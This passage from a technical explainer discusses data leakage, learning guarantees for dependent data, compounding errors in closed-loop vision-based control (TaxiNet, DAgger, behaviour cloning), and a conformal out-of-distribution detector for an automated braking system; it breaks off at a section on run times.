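Splitting individual frames at random hides dependence between frames and drift over time. Suppose engineers pool the frames from many approaches and choose 80% at random for training. A test frame then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set, and a 64% chance of having both. If the car is braking steadily at 7 m/s², the true distance at any frame is within 1 cm of the average of the distances at the two neighbouring frames. A network that memorised the training frames and interpolated between them could therefore achieve a very small error on most test frames, even if it could not handle a new road.

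Engineers call this data leakage. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) gives the example of consecutive video frames split between the training and test sets. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. Machine-learning engineers saw leakage as a problem of splitting or validation, while design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data covered the right scenarios. The engineers usually noticed leakage through general checks or suspicious performance, and rarely used dedicated tools to find it.

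Separating runs is not enough if cars drive the same streets repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found a large geographical overlap in the original nuScenes split and proposed geographically separate splits. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that mapping methods' measured performance dropped significantly under such splits. A few recordings crossed the new boundaries and had to be cut in two, which left some test samples close to training samples. Removing every test sample within 60 m of a training sample barely changed the results.

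Other researchers assign all the data from a place to the same set from the start. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, each city belongs to a single set, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) splits two motorway datasets by recording location. For one of them, highD, the training data come from four locations and the test data from two others. The validation set, used to choose settings, is 20% of the samples from the training locations, so it could contain near-copies of training data even though the test set is separate.

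The right unit for a split depends on what the test is meant to establish:

| Claim to test | What to keep whole |
|---|---|
| The component works on new approaches on familiar roads | Each run |
| It works in new places | Each site, with all its runs |
| It will still work next year | Each period, with the test period last |
| It works on other cars | Each car, with its camera |

Larger units leave fewer independent observations. If the test set covers three cities, the engineer has three observations of how the component performs in a new city, no matter how many frames the test set contains. Reusing the same test set also leaks information, because developers keep the changes that happen to score well on it.

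If the calibration set for prediction intervals contains near-copies of training frames, its errors will be too small and the intervals too narrow. Assigning each whole run to either training or calibration removes this bias, but the frames within a run still violate exchangeability. Lin, Dutta and colleagues make this point about time series in general in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025).

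The braking study may have had this problem, since Cai and colleagues reported in 2022 that they separated the calibration images from the training images at random. If the test images also came from the same approaches as the training images, the test error of 0.06 m probably understates the error on new approaches. This is only an inference, since neither paper compares a random split with a split by run.

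The effect could also be small. For the training data, the 2021 paper mentions varying only the starting distance, the starting speed and the amount of light rain. Images from a new approach might therefore resemble the training images almost as closely as neighbouring frames do. In that case 0.06 m would be a fair estimate for this simulated setting, but weak evidence about other roads or vehicles. Testing on new simulated approaches, kept entirely out of training, would show whether the split mattered.

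### What learning theory recovers

Statisticians can still prove guarantees for dependent data if the dependence fades with time, a property called mixing. The coefficient β(k) measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of events k steps later, and it is zero if those events are independent of the past. For the autoregressive signal, β(k) shrinks at least as fast as |ρ|ᵏ.

A technique that Bin Yu published in 1994 cuts a recording into blocks of length a and takes every other block. The gaps between these blocks make them almost independent. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, use it to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a chosen class satisfies

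expected loss ≤ training loss + M · √(2[(Bp + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ′)] / μ)

where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a). The terms are:

- **M** is the largest possible loss, so the loss must be bounded.
- **Bp** is the size of the model in bits: p parameters of B bits each. There are at most 2 to the power Bp such models, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one fits the training data by luck.
- **μ** is n/(2a), the number of blocks in each alternating set. It replaces n as the sample size.
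- **δ′** is what remains of the permitted failure probability δ after a deduction for treating the blocks as independent. It must be positive.

Longer blocks reduce β(a) but also reduce μ. Metakalard and colleagues find that the best choice is often the shortest block that keeps δ′ positive.

They tested the bound on 200,000 values of an autoregressive signal with ρ = 0.5, using a model with one 32-bit parameter that predicts each value from the previous one. With blocks of 21 values, μ is 4,761. The average squared error in training was 0.98 and the extra term was 3.70, so the guarantee is 4.68. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, since a model that always predicts zero would have an error of about 1.3. A second bound, which uses single values spaced 21 steps apart, lowers the guarantee to below 1.8.

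Bp makes such bounds far looser for neural networks. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, a maximum error of 50 m, and 15,920 images, the bound for independent data has an extra term of almost 1,900 m. Testing one finished network on held-out data removes Bp, because the engineer is no longer choosing among models. With 300 independent test runs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the expected error per run is at most 3.5 m above the measured average.

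*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) studies how fast the error of large neural networks trained by gradient descent falls as data accumulate, when the dependence in the data fades exponentially. A central step in its proof replaces the sample size n with n/(ln n)², up to a constant. For 10,000 frames, this is about 118, ignoring the constant.

This loss of sample size is not always necessary. In 2018 Max Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the parameters of certain linear systems can be learned from one run about as fast as from independent data, even if the dependence does not fade. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) proved a similar result for a broad range of models fitted by least squares, assuming that the model class contains the true relation and that the noise in each output cannot be predicted from the past. Once the recording exceeds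 a minimum length, called the burn-in, the error falls at the same rate as with independent data.

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, relaxed the first assumption for many model classes. For linear regression with d inputs and unpredictable noise W, they proved that after the burn-in

excess error ≤ c · Var(W) · [d + ln(1/δ)] / n

Here c is a constant, the excess error is relative to the best model, and n is the full number of frames. Strong dependence lengthens the burn-in but does not reduce n.

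This is consistent with 10,000 frames being worth only 256. Similar inputs are not a problem for learning if each frame has independent noise, because the noise still averages out. When we estimate an average error, however, the errors are correlated, so they average out more slowly. A recording can therefore be much more useful for training than for testing. But the perception network may not benefit fully, because a vehicle of unusual size pushes the estimates in the same direction throughout a run.

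Braking data come from many separate runs, which allows a different guarantee. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied linear regression on m independent runs of T frames each, again with unpredictable noise. If m is at least on the order of the number of inputs d, the worst-case error is proportional to d/(mT), as if all mT frames were independent. With fewer runs, this error can be larger by a factor of about d/m, or about ten for 100 inputs and 10 runs.

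This result allows the frames within a run to be non-stationary, as when an obstacle comes steadily closer, but new runs must come from the same population as the training runs and be no longer than them. For runs that follow linear dynamics, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the extra length, so runs twice as long could double it. None of these guarantees cover wear or changing seasons, because these change the process that produces the runs.

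## Working out whether feedback makes the error grow

When the perception network's estimates control the brakes, its errors change the car's state, which affects the next image. If the network overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes too gently, so by the next image it is slightly closer to the obstacle and moving slightly faster than it should be.

A deployed component can therefore cause its own covariate shift. A clear image still corresponds to the same distance as in training, but P(x) now depends on how the car brakes. The control network may also receive inputs such as 10 m at 60 km/h, which never occur when the car brakes on time.

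Feedback can also correct errors, as it did for the controller that kept adjusting its braking, but only if the estimate still responds to the car's position. Suppose heavy rain makes the perception network output its constant estimate of 25 m, and the controller always brakes just hard enough to stop 2 m short of the obstacle's estimated position. The car is actually 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. It starts braking at 8.7 m/s², which is more than the 5.3 m/s² it needs. But the controller keeps setting the braking to v²/46, which decreases as the speed v falls, and the car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

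### When errors fade and when they grow

A simple recursion describes both outcomes. Let e(t) be the system's deviation from its intended state at step t. At each step the component adds a new error δ, and the loop multiplies the existing deviation by a factor λ:

e(t+1) = λ · e(t) + δ

Starting from e(0) = 0, the deviation after t steps is

e(t) = δ · (1 + λ + … + λᵗ⁻¹) = δ · (1 − λᵗ) / (1 − λ)

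If λ is below 1, old errors fade and the deviation never exceeds δ/(1 − λ). If λ is above 1, it grows exponentially.

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5δ | 10δ | 15.9δ |
| 50 | 9.9δ | 50δ | 1,164δ |
| Limit | 10δ | none | none |

At 20 images per second, 50 steps take 2.5 seconds. If δ is 1 cm, the deviation by then is about 10 cm with λ = 0.9 and 11.6 m with λ = 1.1.

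The factor λ depends on the vehicle, the controller and the learned component. Suppose a vehicle's deviation from its lane would grow by 10% per step without steering, and the controller removes 20% of the deviation estimated by the network. With accurate estimates, λ is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If every estimate is wrong by d in the same direction, δ has magnitude 0.2d and the deviation settles at 2d, so a constant error of 0.06 m leaves the vehicle 0.12 m off course.

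If the vehicle strays so far that the images become unfamiliar and the network outputs a constant, the steering no longer responds to the deviation and λ rises to 1.1. If the network still responded half as strongly as it should, λ would be 1. A loop can be stable near its training data and unstable farther out, so a test with small disturbances may miss the instability. An engineer can estimate λ by pushing the system off course in simulation by various amounts and measuring how much of the deviation remains after each step.

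The deviation also depends on whether the errors persist. With λ = 0.9, a constant error of size s produces a deviation of 10s. If each δ is instead an independent random error with standard deviation s, the errors partly cancel, and the deviation has a standard deviation of about 2.3s. Dataset shift often causes persistent errors. For example, the double-size vehicle looks too close in every frame.

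### An aircraft that steers by camera

The best closed-loop figures for a vision-based regression component come from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway's centreline. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

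A simple rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle:

steering = −0.74 · (estimated p) − 0.44 · (estimated θ)

Under this rule, with p in metres and θ in degrees, the aircraft settles on a straight path when the steering is zero. A constant error of 1 m in the estimate of p therefore moves the path by 1 m, and each degree of constant heading error moves it by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, so a constant heading error of 2.5° would bring it to that limit.

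Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Each run started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course, with random daytime lighting and weather. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

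The researchers then repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. The conditions that caused trouble included dim morning light and an intersection that hid the runway markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's shadow also moved across the image, and performance became steadier when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

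Replacing the network's outputs with the true values identifies the faulty component, but it does not show whether feedback made the errors larger. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) provide evidence on this in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a grid of about a million points, generated the camera image at each point and recorded the resulting steering command. From these commands they calculated every starting state from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and they did the same for a system with perfect perception.

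With the real network, many more starting states were unsafe, particularly near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and pointing away from the centreline, less of the runway is in the camera's view and the network's estimates become unusually poor, so the steering can take the aircraft off the runway. This pattern matches a λ that rises with the deviation.

TaxiNet remains a common test case. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a version with images of only 8 × 16 pixels. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m from the centreline, pointing 10° off course. After 100 m (20 seconds at 5 m/s), the aircraft could not be relied on to have a 90% chance of being within 1 m of the centreline.

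### Quadratic growth and the DAgger remedy

The theory of compounding errors grew out of imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's inputs and actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the learned rule for choosing actions, called a policy, influences its own future inputs. They proved that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length.

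The proof assumes that in the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. A mistake may lead to states missing from the training data, where the policy could be wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T · Tε = T²ε.

A seven-second stop takes 140 steps. If ε is 0.1% and mistakes have no effect on later inputs, the expected number of mistakes is 0.14. The quadratic upper bound is 19.6, and simple tasks can come within a small factor of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the previous item is always correct, but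 in use it is the model's own prediction. With the same ε and T, the expected number of mistakes in this example is about nine.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy perform the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
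4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The training data then include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the policy has an error rate of ε in these states, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when it leaves a car too close to stop, u can be as large as T and DAgger's bound is quadratic again.

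The method also works for a perception component, where the correct answer comes from measurement rather than an expert's opinion. In simulation, engineers can let the current braking network drive and save every image with its true distance. On a test track, they can reconstruct the distances after each stop.

A drawback of DAgger is that a partly trained policy has to drive during data collection. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use DAgger to train a steering network for a small physical vehicle, but let a network drive only if they can prove that its control loop is stable under a simplified model of the vehicle. Equally large steering errors can have very different consequences, for instance near a sharp bend, so they also change the training loss. It measures how much worse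 the journey becomes if the vehicle takes the network's action once and the expert then steers as well as possible.

### Why continuous actions are harder

The T²ε bound counts an action as wrong if it differs from the expert's at all. This suits a choice between "left" and "right", but a network that outputs a braking force will almost never match the expert's force exactly. Its ε is then close to 1, so the bound is about T² mistakes, which is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that more data does not solve this. Given n exact examples of a curve with limited slope, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still have an exact-match error rate of 100%.

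Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values would make exact matches possible but would leave a rounding error, which may grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that exponential growth can occur even in a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially.

Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. In one numerical version, the state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the policy chooses two actions, u₁ and u₂. One of these systems is in use, but the learner does not know which:

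System A: next x₁ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, next x₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

System B: next x₁ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, next x₂ = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both systems are stable if the actions are zero. In system A, x₁ would grow by 40% per step on its own, but its link with x₂ counteracts that growth.

In the demonstrations x₁ is always zero, and in both systems the expert chooses u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. This cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. A policy that copies the expert must do the same, which removes the link that kept system A stable. The policy must also react in some way to a nonzero x₁, about which the demonstrations contain no information. If it adds a · x₁ to u₁, then at each step x₁ is multiplied by

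1.4 + a in system A, or a − 0.9 in system B

Choosing a = −1.4 would remove the error immediately in system A but multiply it by −2.3 in system B. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives a factor of 1.15 in A and −1.15 in B. In either system, an initial error in x₁ then grows to about 1,080 times its size after 50 steps.

The initial error comes from a separate part of the full construction. Some runs start in a region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve, which the learner can only approximate. The expert moves from there to exactly x₁ = 0, but the learner misses slightly. Every later state with a nonzero x₁ lies in a support gap.

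For a family of such problems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the extra cost in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. For 140 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 926. The result requires several conditions:

- The policy is smooth, so close to x₁ = 0 it behaves almost like a straight line.
- It chooses its action from the current state alone. Any randomness it adds does not depend on the state.
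- The learner has only the expert's recordings and does not know how the system responds to actions.

The training method makes no difference. If the system may be unstable without control, the error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ, and the restrictions on the policy no longer matter.

The conditions also suggest ways to avoid this growth. A learner that knows the system can reject any policy that would make it unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy and the system are stable together, the extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. The multiple contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rate at which disturbances fade. With ρ = 0.9, this factor is 10, as in the recursion.

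Another way to keep the error from growing is to have the policy choose a chunk of several actions and carry them out without checking the state in between. In a stable system, errors fade during each chunk because the actions do not react to them. This would be unsuitable for an unstable system, which needs constant correction.

Policies richer than a fixed linear rule can also help. For example, a system might multiply its single state x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then add the action. Under any fixed rule of the form k · x, the size of x is multiplied by at least 1.1 in one of the two cases. A policy that alternates between −1.1x and 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps in both cases. A policy with memory could instead work out the sign from the system's first response. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing random noise, can also represent rules that the theorem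 does not cover.

The remaining way to limit the growth is to spread out the expert's data, for example by adding small disturbances during the demonstrations so that the expert has to correct them. If the recorded states cover every direction around the expert's path smoothly enough, and the expert's own control loop is stable, the bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Fremont and colleagues did something similar when they retrained TaxiNet on images from random positions up to 8 m from the centreline. With a training set no larger than before, the success rate rose from 55% to 82%, and the share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 3.9%. A version with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. The new images also covered more weather and lighting, so the spread of positions may explain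 only part of the improvement.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested their difficult system in simulation. As ordinary training continued, the validation loss fell while the closed-loop deviation grew. Diffusion policies deviated less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the deviation further. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system settles by itself if the actions do not react to its state.

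This result shows that a small error on recorded data from a stable system does not guarantee a small error in use, though people often infer that it does. It is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that a braking system's errors will grow exponentially. Engineers know the physics of braking well, and the system's control network learned by trial and error in a simulator, not from recordings alone.

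### Loss multiplied by amplification

Many robots have a conventional controller between the learned policy and the motors. The policy outputs a target position for a joint. The controller then pulls the joint toward the target like a spring with stiffness α, and resists motion like a damper with strength β. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses how these two settings affect the policy's errors. If the target is wrong by ξ, the joint's deviation e from the expert's path follows

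mass × acceleration of e = −α · e − β · (speed of e) + α · ξ

A stiffer spring corrects deviations more strongly, but it also passes on more of the target error. If ξ is fresh random noise of intensity σ², the variance of the deviation settles at

σ²α / (2β)

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it.

Seo tested this on a single simulated joint with a mass of 1 kg, using the same random target errors for every setting. A run failed if the deviation exceeded 0.3 within one second. Seo then trained neural networks to control a simulated robot arm that moves a can. The networks learned from the same expert movements at every setting, but Seo recalculated the targets for each. Here a run failed if the joints strayed too far from the expert's path, whether or not the robot delivered the can. To measure amplification, Seo briefly disturbed an action in the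 running system and recorded the largest resulting deviation. The table shows the square of that deviation multiplied by the loss on states from the networks' own runs.

| Setting | Single joint: failures | Robot: validation loss | Robot: loss × amplification | Robot: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, strong damping | 1% | 0.679 | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 0% |
| Stiff, strong damping | 26% | 0.382 | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.3% |
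| Soft, weak damping | 22% | 0.714 | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weak damping | 75% | 0.270 | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest validation loss failed in 89.3% of runs. Multiplying loss by amplification ranks all four settings correctly, but so does the variance formula, which doesn't use the loss. With equal noise, the formula gives variances in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 for the robot's four settings. The experiment therefore shows that amplification matters, but four settings are too few to show that multiplying it by the loss improves the ranking.

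Seo also derived an upper limit on the probability of failure. For a single joint it is

2(T + 1) · exp(−r² / (2ΓL))

where r is the largest acceptable deviation, L is the validation loss plus an allowance for new data, and Γ is the loop's amplification. In a stable loop, Γ stays bounded however long the task lasts, so the T² growth of the older theory does not apply. The limit is very loose, though. For the best single-joint setting it exceeds 100%, while the simulated failure rate was 1%. It is more useful for comparing controllers than for certifying one.

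The analysis assumes that successive errors are independent and average to zero. If the target is always wrong by the same amount, the joint comes to rest at e = ξ, whatever the stiffness and damping. A softer controller therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not the effect of a constant error caused by dataset shift.

### Data collected under an existing controller

Engineers usually have to collect data while a human or an older controller is choosing the vehicle's actions, and those choices affect what the data seem to show.

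Suppose engineers want to predict a car's deceleration from its braking force, using recordings of human drivers. The drivers brake harder when the road slopes downhill, but nobody records the slope. If they compensate exactly for the slope, the car always slows at the same rate, and the recordings show no relation between force and deceleration. A component trained on them would predict that braking harder has no effect. Engineers can avoid this mistake by adding small random changes to the braking force and recording them. The deceleration varies with these changes, so engineers can use them to estimate the true effect of the brakes.

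Replacing the drivers with a new controller then causes a concept shift. The road's slope is an unrecorded variable, like the size of the vehicle ahead. A large braking force usually meant a downhill road when humans were driving, but it does not under a controller that ignores the slope. P(y|x) changes even though the car and the roads are the same, so feedback does not always cause a covariate shift.

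A component's errors can also reinforce themselves when its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. In recordings of good drivers, gentle braking suggests that the obstacle is far away, so a distance network that received the current braking force as an input would learn to associate the two. In operation, however, the braking force depends on the network's own earlier estimates. If the network overestimated the distance, the car would brake gently, and that input would push the network towards another overestimate.

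*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) reports this effect in simulated robot arms. Policies trained on noisy readings of an object's position learned to rely partly on the arm's position, because human demonstrators steer toward the object. On recorded states, the policies gave the reading a weight of V/(V + s²), where s² is the variance of the reading noise and V is the variance of the error in the object position inferred from the arm. This weighting matches the Gaussian calculation for blurred images, and it makes the policies look robust to wrong readings.

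Most of that protection disappeared when the policies controlled the arm. Malili shifted the readings by 10 mm throughout each run. All 15 policies that passed the study's checks responded more strongly to the shift than they had on recorded states, and eight followed the false reading almost completely. When a policy steers toward the wrong place, the arm moves to a position that agrees with the false reading. Testing a component's sensitivity on recorded data can therefore overstate its robustness in use.

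*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) separates the bias from data collection from the shift that deployment causes. The bias arises because the existing controller reacts to disturbances, so its actions are correlated with them and a network can learn the noise as if it were part of the system. The shift occurs when the trained network changes which states the system visits. Lippi estimates this change near a stable operating point with a matrix version of δ/(1 − λ).

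Lippi tested both effects on a Duffing oscillator, a simple model of a joint that becomes stiffer as it bends:

next x = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + action + noise

A conventional controller made the joint follow a small wave with an amplitude of 0.3, at which the cubic term is negligible. A network trained on 150 samples of this motion then helped the controller follow a much larger wave. The system with the frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 simulated runs. In the other 36, its mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 for a network that kept learning during operation.

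Lippi also tested a method that removes the data-collection bias before training, but this was not enough to make the frozen model reliable. The model still failed to follow the large wave, with a mean squared error of 0.21 and an amplitude error of 48%.

The recursion helps explain the divergence. If we ignore the controller's response to speed, each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1.05 + 0.45x² − 0.60. This factor is 0.49 at x = 0.3 but exceeds 1 beyond about x = 1.1. The calibration data came entirely from the region where this factor is below 1 and the loop shrinks errors.

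However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback. Lippi changed the task from a small wave to a large one, which would have moved the system into a support gap even without the network's influence. The 64% failure rate therefore reflects both the shift imposed by the new task and the shift caused by the network. To separate them, Lippi could run the frozen network on the original small wave, where any change in the distribution of states would come from the network.

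## Detecting the shift while the system runs

A braking system has no access to the true distances while the car is moving, so a monitor can't measure the system's error and has to work from the images instead. In 2021, Cai and colleagues built a detector that measures how badly a neural network reproduces each image, compares the result with those for ordinary images, and raises an alarm when unusual frames persist.

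### Scoring how unusual an image is

The comparison follows a method called inductive conformal anomaly detection. Before deployment, the developers give each of the 3,980 calibration images a nonconformity score, which measures how much the image differs from the training data. In operation, the system also scores each new image and computes its p-value, the fraction of calibration images that score at least as high. If 40 of the 3,980 do, the p-value is about 0.01.

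If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is about 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this kind of guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector with a useless score would meet it and still miss nearly all the strange images.

The braking detector gets its scores from a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image into a probability distribution over 1,024 numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder turns a sample from this distribution back into an image. The network was trained on images with little rain, so it should reconstruct such images well and images with heavy rain badly. The basic score is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the original and reconstructed images.

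Cai and colleagues used a version conditioned on the predicted distance so that the detector could take account of the component's output as well as its input. During training, a small extra network turns the distance estimate into an expected distribution of latent variables, and a penalty pulls the encoder's distribution towards it. Images taken at similar distances therefore get similar latent variables. However, as they described the method in 2022, the copies in operation come from the encoder's distribution, so the distance estimate affects the basic score only through what the network learned in training.

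The basic score treats all pixels alike, although many have no influence on the distance estimate. A roadside sign that the autoencoder reproduces badly can raise the score without making the estimate any worse. Cai and colleagues therefore added layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output. It starts from the distance estimate and works backwards through the layers, dividing the estimate among the units that contributed to it, until each pixel has a share r. The weighted score is

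score = average of r · (pixel − copied pixel)², over all pixels

This score tends to rise when the vehicle ahead fills more of the image, because more pixels are then relevant. In 2022 Cai and colleagues divided each image's shares by their total, which should reduce this effect, but they reported the same alarm counts as in 2021.

A single copy gives a noisy score, so in operation the detector usually samples the latent distribution ten times per frame, producing ten copies, each with its own score and p-value.

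### From ten p-values to an alarm

The detector combines the ten p-values with a martingale, which works like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the gambler's money by

ε · p^(ε − 1)

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence that small p-values are too common. To avoid having to choose ε, the detector averages the result over all its values:

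M = ∫ ε¹⁰ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₀)^(ε − 1) dε, from 0 to 1

M can become enormous, so the detector works with its natural logarithm. A cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) then adds up the evidence from successive frames:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln M(t − 1) − 4)

The 4 is an allowance that stops S from creeping upwards in normal driving. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 40.

Suppose S is zero when the car enters heavy rain, where all ten p-values are 0.01 in every frame. The logarithm of M is then about 19, so each frame adds 15 to S. Three such frames bring S to 45, which is enough to trigger the alarm. Because the formula uses the previous frame's M, the alarm comes while the detector is processing the fourth frame, 0.15 seconds after the first rainy one. At 20 m/s the car has travelled 3 m by then.

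The table shows how other sets of p-values would change S if it were well above zero.

| The ten p-values | ln M | Change in S |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| All 0.1 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| All 0.01 | 19.0 | +15.0 |
| All 1/3,981 | 49.4 | +45.4 |
| Nine at 0.5, one at 1/3,981 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Nine at 0.5, one at 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows a flaw in the p-value formula. If a copy scores higher than every calibration image, its p-value, the fraction of calibration images that score at least as high, is 0. Raising 0 to a negative power gives infinity, so a single such copy sets off the alarm at once, even if the other nine are ordinary. The published algorithm has no rule for this case. It can happen without any shift, since an ordinary image has a 1 in 3,981 chance of scoring higher than every calibration image.

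The standard remedy is to count the new image as one of the set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the formula

p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 3,980 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/3,981. One extreme copy among nine ordinary ones no longer causes an alarm, but a single frame still does if all ten of its copies are extreme.

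### The alarm counts

Cai and colleagues counted a normal run as a false alarm if the detector raised an alarm at any point, and a shifted run as a miss if it never raised one. The ranges in the table cover settings of 5, 10 and 20 copies per frame.

| Type of shift | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (heavy rain) | Basic | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| | Weighted | 3–4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
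| Target shift (missing distances) | Basic | not given | 11–14 of 50 |
| | Weighted | not given | 2–3 of 50 |
| Label concept shift (double-size vehicle) | Basic | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| | Weighted | 3–4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Relevance weighting clearly helped with the missing distances, since a drop from 11 misses to 2 is unlikely to be chance. It is less certain that the weighting increases false alarms, because 50 runs are too few to distinguish reliably between a detector that raises none and one that raises three. The basic score raised none, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, or about one in 17 approaches.

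The target-shift result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm figure, since a detector that raised an alarm in every run would have no misses. Cai and colleagues do not explain the omission, but it may be because every approach from 50 m passes through the missing band from 15 m to 45 m, so a full approach could not serve as a normal run. Runs that start within 15 m of the obstacle would have provided a figure.

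The rain test was also fairly easy because it left out settings between 20 and 30, the mild shifts that are hardest to detect. The double-size vehicle set off an alarm in every run, so its images must have differed from the training images in more than apparent size. If size had been the only difference, each image would have matched one of a normal vehicle at half the distance.

In an earlier test, from 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 108 normal runs and 92 in which the rain setting gradually rose past 20, by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. Their first detector, which had no conditioning on distance and no relevance weighting, detected all 92 shifts and raised at most two false alarms. Its alarms came an average of 18 to 20 frames after the rain passed 20. The setting had typically reached only 22 to 29 by then, but a car at 97 km/h covers about 24 m in 18 frames.

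Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, showed that much of this performance came from adding up evidence over time. For single frames, M values in normal and rainy conditions overlapped by about 32%, so no threshold on M could separate them cleanly. The cumulative sum reduced false alarms almost to zero.

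They also said they had searched for allowances and thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms. They seem to have searched on the same 200 runs that they used for the results, which would make the detector look better than it would on new runs. The simulation stopped as soon as an alarm sounded, so the test does not show whether the alarm came early enough to prevent a collision.

### Run times

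The detector has to finish before the next image arrives, 50 milliseconds later. Cai and colleagues measured these times in 2021 on a desktop computer with a graphics card:

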